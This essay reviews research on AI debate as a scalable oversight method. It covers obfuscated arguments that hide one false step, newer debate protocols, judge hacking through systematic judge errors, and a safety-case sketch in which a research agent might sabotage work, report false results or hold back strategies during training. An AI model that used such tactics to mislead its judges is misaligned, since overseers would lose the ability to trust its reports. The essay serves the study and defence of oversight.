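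This made ambiguity more useful to a dishonest debater. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside, a debater argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg's displacement would increase and water would spill over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. Water would spill if the ice and air together displaced more water, but they don't. Whichever half of the argument the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could switch to the meaning of "displacement" that made it true. To prevent this, the team used cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent that doesn't know which claim later came under attack. With human debaters, they approximated this by going back and replaying the debate when an answer came as a surprise.

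Debaters could also look better by being overconfident. If one debater calls a claim 99.99% certain and the other correctly says 98%, the overconfident debater will look better whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. The team switched to a scoring rule that gives honest probabilities the highest average score.

### An argument with one false step

The failure they couldn't repair first appeared in a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. Barnes, who was arguing both sides, believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake, even with access to everything the dishonest side knew.

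Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) called this an obfuscated argument and illustrated it with a very large number that isn't prime. To make their example concrete, suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two different primes. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so the debater splits that range into 1,000 intervals and claims of each one that it contains no factor. Exactly 999 of these claims are true.

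The honest debater knows that one claim is false but not which one, because finding it would be a step towards factoring the number. The honest debater can only pick an interval at random and ask for another split. After two rounds, the chance that the chosen interval contains the factor is one in a million. The debate ends with a range small enough for the judge to check, the judge finds no factor there, and the dishonest debater wins.

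The judge can't simply disregard every argument that an opponent says is flawed. The honest debater also has a long argument, a proof that the fast test works, and the dishonest debater can claim that it contains a mistake somewhere. The judge would then have to reject this true argument along with the false one. Accepting every argument that hasn't been refuted doesn't solve the problem, because the judge would then accept the false argument too.

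Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They also gave a recipe from formal logic that has no such giveaway. To defend a false claim $F$, the debater picks a statement $A$ that both debaters think is about 50% likely, and claims both $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$ (if $A$, then $F$). Since $F$ is false, exactly one of these is false. The debater then supports $A$ with another uncertain statement, $B$, by claiming

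$$B \Rightarrow A \quad\text{and}\quad (B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$$

Both of these claims are true if $A$ is true, and exactly one is false if $A$ is false. The debater can split $A \Rightarrow F$ in the same way, and so on, without adding a second false claim. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks ten of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one.

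The researchers believed they could build false arguments like this, in ordinary language, for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments looked similar. When the researchers wrote out two of these for a layperson, each had around 30 claims before it was half finished, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. An expert may suspect a false argument because of long experience with similar problems, but that experience is hard to convey to a judge. However, when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, they were told that nobody had tested this systematically.

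### Why short debates miss it

A debate about a story is unlikely to contain an obfuscated argument. Both debaters have the whole text, and the argument for an answer usually rests on a few quotations. If a quotation is misleading, the opponent can look for the passage that shows why, so a dishonest debater can't easily hide a flaw from an honest one. Word limits also prevent debaters from making hundreds of claims in a single turn, though a debate could still reach that many by splitting claims over many rounds.

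Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the original debate proposal and the 2019 experiments, thinks later research has missed the problem for similar reasons. In a forum comment, he called the experiments since the original paper, on debate and other oversight methods, "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". Adding participants wouldn't be enough to fix this, since testing a thousand judges on three-step arguments would still reveal nothing about thousand-step ones. Irving also thought Barnes's experiments differed from some later ones in having a high accuracy target. A team whose judges reach 84% accuracy could stop there if it only had to beat consultancy, but with a 90% target it has to investigate why the judges still fail.

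Current models may also be poor debaters. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that when models debate, "it just gets a few steps and then falls apart", whereas people can debate for hours and make hundreds of points. This fits the experiments in which extra rounds didn't help. Irving expects superintelligent models to sustain long debates, and thinks obfuscated arguments could then affect any scalable oversight method that relies on models explaining their work. If so, the absence of obfuscated arguments in today's transcripts is weak evidence that they won't appear later. However, a model can write a long false proof in one turn without being able to sustain a long debate, so experimenters could study part of the problem now.

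### What the theoretical protocols guarantee

The 1,000-interval argument works because the honest debater has less computing power than it would take to find the flaw. The original theorem about debate doesn't cover this case because it gives the debaters unlimited power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops that assumption. Under its protocol, an honest debater with limited power can win, and the judge may need to check only a single step. But the debaters must be able to work through the whole argument in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is a serious restriction because an AI may reach an answer by a short route that people can't follow, while the version they can follow is too long for the AI to write out.

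An experimenter can test whether a question meets this condition by having a debater write out a complete argument and asking judges whether they can check each step. The experimenter can then plant an error in the argument and see whether a second debater finds it by going through every step.

The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for arguments too long to write out. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, says how probable each one is, so it doesn't have to name the false one. In the example, the estimator could give every interval a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. The prover would struggle to show that any estimate was wrong, because it doesn't know where the factor is either. The protocol guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computation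 as the opponent uses.

But an estimator could use the same tactic against a true argument. If 1,000 independent claims each have a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. The guarantee therefore requires that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the conclusion. This requirement, called stability, excludes some correct arguments. Irving adds that the prover must be able to answer the smaller claims correctly, and that the two debaters should be the same or similar models, since a stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't handle.

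Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out two more limits. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. The estimator's winning strategy may also depend on the prover's in complicated ways, which makes training harder. Their own protocol covers the same kinds of problem but applies to each question individually, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

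They explain it with a claim that is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it. Suppose the first debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are misdescribed, and an opponent who picks one at random has about a one in four chance of exposing a false statement. If the first debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could reverse the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets the opponent object that an argument is this sensitive, and the first debater then loses.

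The sensitivity of an argument is a number, $\rho$, which is 4 when two-thirds of the papers are said to support the claim. If the debaters break claims down $d$ times, a single debate exposes a false answer with a probability of at least

$$\rho^{-d}$$

With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, each debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching the false answer, so about 190 debates would give a 95% chance. If each claim were split into 99, checking everything would mean ruling on 970,299 claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only for verdicts can do much better.

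For an argument that needs every step to be true, $\rho$ is the number of steps, so the proof offers no shortcut for the 1,000-interval argument. The newer protocols exclude such arguments, even correct ones. How much this matters depends on how often important conclusions have sturdier arguments that can survive a wrong step. Li and colleagues think people should distrust any argument that combines fuzzy human judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or sturdy enough for debaters to check.

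To help settle this, a team could take questions with known answers, ask models to defend the correct ones, and count how many of the arguments fall below a given sensitivity. The team could repeat this calculation on target questions without an answer key, because it uses only the debater's own claims and the rule for combining them. The results would show whether the arguments were stable enough for the theorem to apply, but not whether the rule for combining the claims was right. Researchers could also test the assumption about similar debaters by giving the prover progressively stronger models. But the theorems show only that honest play would win, and training might still fail to produce it.

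### When the judge makes the same mistake every time

In these protocols, the judge's verdict on the final small claim counts as correct. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) object in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of small claims. A dishonest debater can't do much with random mistakes, but if the mistakes are predictable, the debater can try to build an argument that always ends in a claim the judge gets wrong. The judge's accuracy on the worst claims a debater can reach then matters much more than average accuracy. Most studies can't measure this worst-case accuracy because the experimenters choose the claims.

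Irving considers systematic human error a big issue. He gives the example of AI companies that plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, where people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes. If everyone who judges a scheme shares that bias, even a full examination of every step would reach the wrong conclusion, and so would a debate that faithfully imitates it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, looks for protocols that can still work despite some of these errors.

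Voudouris and colleagues suggest juries with diverse members. The benefit depends on the members making different mistakes. If judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and a majority vote of seven 3.3%. If all the judges are wrong about the same 20% of claims, a jury of any size is wrong 20% of the time, and a dishonest debater still knows to steer the argument toward those claims.

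Model judges are closer to the second case. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, panels of identical models also tended to preserve the majority's error. Choosing judges whose mistakes differ might work better, but *SLMJury* notes that this requires knowing which questions each judge gets wrong. Experimenters know this for proxy tasks, but for target questions they would have to assume that judges who made different mistakes on the proxy tasks still do.

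### Provoking a failure on purpose

In a more direct test, the experimenter first names a failure, then writes questions that should provoke it and checks that it appears under the ordinary rules. Testing a remedy makes sense only after that check, because a remedy can't prevent a failure that wasn't going to happen.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) followed this approach through to a remedy. They named four weaknesses in human judges: giving too much weight to early information, missing logical fallacies, being impressed by jargon and preferring longer arguments. They then had models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits. For each story they made one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones, in each of which one side exploited one of the weaknesses. That side accused the real culprit in half of the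 altered debates and an innocent suspect in the other half.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. The alterations moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four weaknesses ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had kept only alterations that swayed at least one of six model judges and moved none the other way, so the average effect of such tactics may be smaller.

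The experiment also left out debate's main defence, the opponent's reply. The researchers rewrote only one side's speeches, so the other side never had a chance to point out the new fallacy or translate the jargon. A reply might have helped, since the 88 people who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, although those 88 may simply have been more careful readers.

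Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the pair in which the accusing side spoke second may have been harder.

Liu and colleagues suggested having judges assess the evidence and logic before deciding, but didn't test this or any other remedy. They also found that people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. A follow-up could give half the judges a checklist directing them to physical evidence, and let the opponent respond to the altered speeches in half the debates. This would test both remedies on a failure that the researchers have already produced.

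No dataset published in 2025 or 2026 appears to do the same for obfuscated arguments, though Irving has said that he and his colleagues hope to build some. A simple first version could use the prime-number example. The experimenter secretly multiplies two large primes, and so knows which of the 1,000 claims is false even though the debaters don't. For comparison, the experimenter also uses prime numbers, for which all 1,000 claims are true. Judges would see the same form of argument in both cases, without access to the fast test.

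The experimenter would confirm the failure by asking the honest debater to name the false interval, which it should manage no more often than chance, and by checking that judges often accept the false argument. The test of a remedy would then have to count mistakes on both kinds of number. A rule against sensitive arguments would reject every argument here, true or false, so a team that tested only false arguments would give it a perfect score. The next version could use physics or software questions, where an honest debater may have a less sensitive argument that a good remedy should accept.

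An apparent failure can also come from a flawed answer key. In early 2026, experiments on a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks found that judges wrongly accepted answers at a rate of 90% after debate, compared with 30% after a consultant's opening statement alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes failures of this kind to gaps between what the tasks asked for and what their tests checked. The researchers rebuilt the set to close these gaps, because debate rewards a critic for finding them. A team that builds questions to provoke a failure should therefore read some transcripts before blaming the judge.

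A pass shows that a remedy works against a known failure, at the lengths and skill levels tested, but a trained debater might find another way to win. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain in detail why their critic kept the judge's performance stable, which makes it hard to predict when it would stop. They also expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect in subjective fields than in mathematics. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues raised a similar concern about their own target. Even if their rules had survived every dishonest strategy people could devise, they might still have been uncertain whether the rules would hold against debaters more skilled than any person.

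## Deciding whether the results confirm debate or count against it

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, and no experiment since has settled whether it works. Critics and supporters can both explain results they didn't expect. A critic can say that a successful experiment used an easy proxy task, on which the judge only needed to see the right quotation. A supporter can say that a failed experiment had weak debaters, poor rules or a question that doesn't suit debate. Any of these explanations may be true, but someone who offers one for every unexpected result will never have to change their mind about debate.

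### When an explanation is legitimate

Explaining away a result is reasonable if the explanation leads to a new prediction and someone then tests it. One explanation for the null results of 2022 was that the judges could read the story for themselves. If so, debate should help judges who can't read it. Michael and colleagues tested this with people as debaters and found that it did. Anyone who accepts this explanation should also expect debate to help less when the judge already has all the evidence, and the 2024 experiments with model judges found roughly that.

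Those experiments led to another explanation, that the researchers had only prompted their debaters and not trained them. Several of the same researchers then trained debaters in the 2026 Google DeepMind experiment, with encouraging results. But in 2026 they mainly looked at whether training with a critic improved Alice's solutions, whereas in 2024 the researchers had compared the judge's accuracy with and without a debate. To test the explanation directly, researchers could have the 2024 judges assess debates between trained debaters on the 2024 questions.

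Other explanations only protect debate from evidence against it. "The debaters aren't good enough yet" can explain every null result until models are superhuman, unless the person offering it says how good the debaters would have to be. Irving's complaint that models' debates break down after a few steps could become such a standard. For example, supporters could agree that a null result counts against debate once the debaters' accuracy no longer drops between the third turn and the twentieth. Likewise, a critic who dismisses a success because the task was too easy should name a harder task and predict that debate will fail on it.

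Kenton and colleagues offer an explanation that could be tested in this way. Their judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, not her working. Even if Bob found a flaw in the working, the judge still had to decide whether the answer was right, which is much harder than confirming the flaw. The researchers think this removed some of debate's theoretical advantage. If so, debate should help more when judges rule on the reasoning itself, as they would with a mathematical proof.

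### Whether anyone said in advance what failure would be

No published debate study appears to have stated beforehand which result would count against debate. *Confirmation bias* came fairly close by listing eight predictions, including that people who had talked to an assistant would be more accurate than the assistant's own answers. That prediction failed, although the researchers had recruited enough people to have an 85% chance of detecting even a small advantage. But the predictions were about conversations with an assistant, with or without arguments for both answers, not a full debate.

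The physics debates at OpenAI had a fixed target of judges being right more than 90% of the time. Obfuscated arguments kept the team from reaching it, and Irving and others then looked for new rules that would avoid the problem. Missing the target counted against the rules the team had tried, but nobody had said how many sets of rules could fail before debate itself was in doubt.

In the first runs of the Google DeepMind experiment, before the researchers introduced a word limit, Bob beat Alice almost every time by exploiting the judge. If the researchers had agreed to judge debate by those runs, it would have failed. They changed the rules instead, which is normal in engineering, and they acknowledge that debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default, unless the rules restrict the players. Their results therefore support debate with short critiques and count against debate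 without a word limit.

Carro and colleagues could easily have set a failure condition, because they recorded how many people switched towards the right answer and how many switched away from it. For example, they could have said that debate would fail if at least as many people switched away from the right answer as towards it. Readers would then have known that the favourable result had passed a test chosen before anyone saw the data.

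### How far one result should change someone's mind

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that debate works on target questions. The researcher plans an experiment on a proxy task, and expects a positive result with a probability of 70% if debate works on target questions and 50% if it doesn't. The 50% is high because debate can help on a proxy task for reasons that don't carry over, such as showing the judge a quotation. If the result is positive, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that debate works:

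$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.5} = 0.375$$

The numerator is the chance that debate works and the result is positive. The denominator adds the chance that debate doesn't work and the result is still positive. The researcher's confidence that debate works therefore rises from 30% to 37.5%.

Now suppose a second experiment of the same kind finds no effect. A null result has a probability of 30% if debate works and 50% if it doesn't, so the researcher's confidence falls to

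$$\frac{0.375 \times 0.3}{0.375 \times 0.3 + 0.625 \times 0.5} \approx 0.265$$

After two experiments, the researcher is slightly less confident than at the start. Further experiments of this kind would help only slowly. If ten of them produced seven positive results, the average expected if debate works, the researcher's confidence would be about 49%. If they produced five, the average expected if it doesn't, it would be about 15%. Even this slow progress assumes that the experiments are independent. Real studies often share a set of questions, such as QuALITY, so they also share the ways those questions differ from target questions.

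Suppose debate still has a 70% chance of passing a more discriminating test if it works on target questions, but only a 10% chance if it doesn't. One positive result would raise the researcher's confidence from 30% to 75%, and one null result would lower it to 12.5%. This test is more informative because debate is much less likely to pass it if debate doesn't work. An experimenter might build such a test by training the debaters to win, including long arguments that contain a single false step, and comparing debate with both open consultancy and a consultant who is wrong half the time.

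These probabilities are matters of judgement, since nobody can collect data on how often methods that fail on target questions succeed on proxy tasks. Writing them down before an experiment is still useful, because it makes the result harder to explain away afterwards. If someone responds to a null result by saying the debaters were too weak for the experiment to show anything, they imply that a null result was about equally likely whether or not debate works. A positive result would then have been equally uninformative, so a supporter who would have counted it as evidence for debate can't consistently use this excuse.

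### How researchers read the evidence

Kenton and colleagues call their results a positive update on whether debate is feasible. They describe the gain in peak accuracy as small, and put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak without anyone having to stop the training at the right moment. Earlier experiments had mostly tested untrained debaters or given the debaters information that the judge lacked, so this experiment was closer to how developers would use debate.

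The researchers also tried two ways of protecting the judge without a critic. When the judge compared pairs of solutions, Alice learned to exploit it faster than in the baseline. When Alice had to write solutions in numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell rapidly. These failures make it less likely that just any change to the procedure would have helped. The researchers also suggest that debate should keep working as models improve, because the critic is the same model as the solver and improves with it.

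It is fair to count the result as some evidence for debate, because the experiment could have gone badly, and in the similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, judge hacking got worse. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the same result would be if debate fails on target questions. That probability isn't negligible, because mathematics problems have definite answers that a judge can partly work out alone. Kenton and colleagues themselves say that the most critical open question is whether the benefits transfer to tasks whose answers nobody can check.

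Irving thinks current experiments can't answer that question because they are "not in the right regime yet". In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving expected a sudden change as models pass human ability, since developers have no data from beyond that point. Behaviour that looks good in one setting may not carry over to another. Irving's example was Sparrow, a chatbot that Google DeepMind trained to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote racist poems.

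Irving also said that a program that learns to play Go by beating an opponent of fixed strength picks up tricks that work only on that opponent, and then loses badly to a stronger one. A model that trains against a fixed judge could likewise learn tricks that work only on that judge.

Irving wants researchers to learn about superintelligent models before they exist, and describes several ways to do it. Companies mostly study their most capable models. Researchers can also design small experiments around an obstacle they expect to matter later, or model a superintelligent system mathematically and ask whether an oversight method would work in that model. Irving says nobody can currently prove that any of the methods in use would work at scale, even in a simplified setting.

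Irving's objection applies to successes as well as failures. In the terms of the example, current experiments are about as likely to succeed whether or not debate works on target questions. But theory has a similar weakness, because a mathematical model of a superintelligent system is also a stand-in and may leave out something that matters. Resolution, the organisation Irving co-founded, accepts that its proofs will concern toy models and that experiments could always add to the confidence they give. Experiments can also find problems that theorists have missed. People arguing about physics puzzles discovered obfuscated arguments before there was a mathematical account of them.

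Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic. *Transcript*, posted by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records a 90-minute debate between Yudkowsky and Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. They began by taking turns stating beliefs, while the listener raised or lowered a hand to show how much he disagreed. Yudkowsky first said that today's institutions, or any much like them, could not align superintelligent AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

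Because this is a claim about institutions, debate experiments bear on it only indirectly. Someone who holds it could accept every positive result so far and still expect disaster, because a sound method could still fail if nobody was able to use it properly. Researchers needed several attempts to find the word limit, and they had an answer key and could fail without serious consequences. A company training a superintelligent system would have to find the right rules without an answer key, notice when a critic had begun to mislead the judge, and stop in time even if its competitors didn't.

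A person with this view might give debate only a 2% chance of working in practice. With the probabilities in the example, a positive result would raise that to 2.8%, or to 12.5% if the test was the more discriminating one. So a pessimist can reasonably ignore most of the existing studies, but not a success on a test that debate would probably have failed if it didn't work. Evidence about institutions would also be relevant, such as a company setting a failure condition in advance and then halting a training run because of it.

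### Why work on debate continues

Deciding whether to keep working on debate is different from deciding whether it works. A method with a 26.5% chance of success is worth pursuing if it could prevent a catastrophe and the alternatives are no better. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who helped propose debate, thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano hopes AIs will find the solution themselves.

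Switching to another oversight method might not avoid debate's problems. Irving argues that obfuscated arguments could also defeat amplification, in which people answer a hard question by giving parts of it to copies of a model, and constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses against written principles. Irving also expects the leading AI companies to rely on some form of scalable oversight, along with monitoring and training that gives models a good character. If so, companies will use these methods whether or not anyone has confirmed that they work, and research can still help them choose between versions.

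Researchers also keep working on debate because of its theory. A null result can only show that the debaters, the judge or the questions didn't meet a theorem's assumptions, not that the theorem is false. This is a good reason to continue if researchers then measure those assumptions, for instance by checking how many correct arguments are too sensitive for the protocol to handle. Otherwise, they could keep revising the theorem after each failure without learning whether it applies to any question people care about.

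In 2026, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, which made the decision six weeks after their first conversation. The base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The grant covers learning theory, complexity theory, agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems), philosophy, the study of models' personas and scalable oversight, among other areas. Debate is only one of several methods within scalable oversight, so the grant should not be read as a verdict on it.

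One purpose of the grant is to find evidence that alignment is hard, so good evidence that debate fails would be a useful result for Resolution. In its launch announcement, the organisation said it knew of no approach that was highly likely to succeed on its own. It also said that even if the rules of debate make honesty the best strategy, debate would be useless if practical training never led models to that strategy. However, the announced conditions on the additional $52 million concern hiring and computing rather than research results, so they would not force a decision about debate.

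### Testing the parts of a safety case

Breaking "debate works" into smaller claims makes it easier to say what would count against debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) does this for one possible use. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe enough. In the paper's example, an AI company uses an AI agent for its own research and worries that the agent will sabotage the work, perhaps by reporting false results.

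The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a research question, works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The company trained the agent through debate and continues that training while the agent is in use. Before anyone relies on the paper, another version of the model debates it several times, and the company accepts it only if it passes every time.

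The argument for safety depends on four claims: the agent has learned to play the debate game well, playing well means being honest most of the time, the agent will stay honest while in use, and the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. If each claim independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 41%.

The claim that good play means honesty is the hardest to check, because nobody can compare the agent's answers with the truth. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare the debate with an imaginary procedure, far too large to run in full, that examines every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on each branch. They argue that the debate reaches nearly the same verdict as this procedure, and that the procedure is usually right.

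The table divides the claim about honesty into five smaller claims, which come from Buhl and colleagues. The test of training a critic further against an unchanging agent is also theirs. The other tests are suggestions, and the experimenters would have to set exact thresholds before starting.

| Claim | Result that would count for it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play well | A critic that trains for much longer against an unchanging copy of the agent barely lowers its reward | The critic lowers the reward a lot, or the test misses an agent that researchers have taught to hold back |
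| Debate matches the full procedure | On questions small enough to examine in full, the verdicts agree even when an argument has one hidden flaw | Agreement falls steadily as arguments get longer |
| The full procedure finds the truth | Judges who rule on every branch get new questions right | They accept false conclusions, for instance because a word changes meaning between branches |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | People paid to find a kind of claim that most judges get wrong can't find one | They find one, and debaters learn to steer arguments towards it |
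| Model judges that imitate people do so accurately | People and model judges give the same verdicts on debates that neither has seen | Trained debaters win over the model judge with arguments that people reject |
| Small changes in probability don't alter the conclusion | Most verdicts on real research questions survive small changes to the debaters' estimates | Many verdicts flip |
| The agent stays honest in use | Errors stay below an agreed limit when the type of work changes | Errors pass the limit before further training corrects them |
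| The setting tolerates the remaining errors | A team that plants as many errors as the limit allows can't cause serious harm | The team causes serious harm with fewer errors |

Most existing debate experiments measure how well judges do. That is only part of this argument, which is one reason even a clear result about judges couldn't settle whether debate works. The Google DeepMind experiment also provides some evidence about whether the debaters have learned to play well. Kenton and colleagues had Alice and Bob play against versions of each other from slightly earlier and later in training. After about 40% of the training, neither was clearly improving. This suggests that training had settled, but possibly on strategies that weren't the best available. Buhl and colleagues worry particularly about a model that deliberately avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it, and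 they don't yet know how to rule this out.

Experimenters can measure whether a longer-trained critic lowers the agent's reward, whether debate agrees with the full procedure, and whether small changes flip the verdict, all without an answer key. They could therefore run these tests on target questions, though comparing debate with the full procedure requires questions small enough to examine in full. Testing whether the full procedure finds the truth does need a key, as does measuring judges' errors. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure. When there is no key, they suggest checking whether verdicts look reasonable and whether judges fall for known biases, but they acknowledge that this would miss unknown biases.

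If many verdicts flip after small changes, the protocol Buhl and colleagues have in mind gives no answer to those questions, which makes it less useful but not unsafe. But if debaters can exploit an error that most judges share, the agent may learn to give false answers, and the safety argument fails. Buhl and colleagues don't believe anyone could make a strong safety case of this kind yet. They left the evidence for some claims blank, including the one about small changes in probability.

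*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Those industries use a safety case to guide decisions about hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have tended to present one as a justification after development. A company following the older practice would use a table like this one from the start of a project and decide at each stage what to change or stop if a test failed.

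### What confirming or dropping debate would take

A failed experiment should usually count against the particular rules the researchers used, or against using debate for that kind of question. To count against debate as a whole, an experiment would have to address the usual explanations for failure in advance. It would need trained debaters who can sustain a long argument, a judge whose accuracy the experimenters have measured, and questions whose true answers can be supported with arguments that the debaters can make and the judge can check. Supporters of debate would also have to agree beforehand that testing a fixed number of rule sets is a fair attempt. If none of those rule sets did better than open consultancy or the judge working alone, and other teams found the same, it would be reasonable to move most of the effort to other methods.

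Confirming debate for a particular use should be equally demanding. Critics would choose some of the tasks, including ones where they expected debate to fail, and the researchers would set the rules before seeing those tasks. Debate would have to beat the same baselines and keep its advantage as the debaters became more capable than the judge. The acceptable error rate should depend on the use. A company that resets its research agent every 12 hours can tolerate mistakes that would be unacceptable in a decision it can't reverse.
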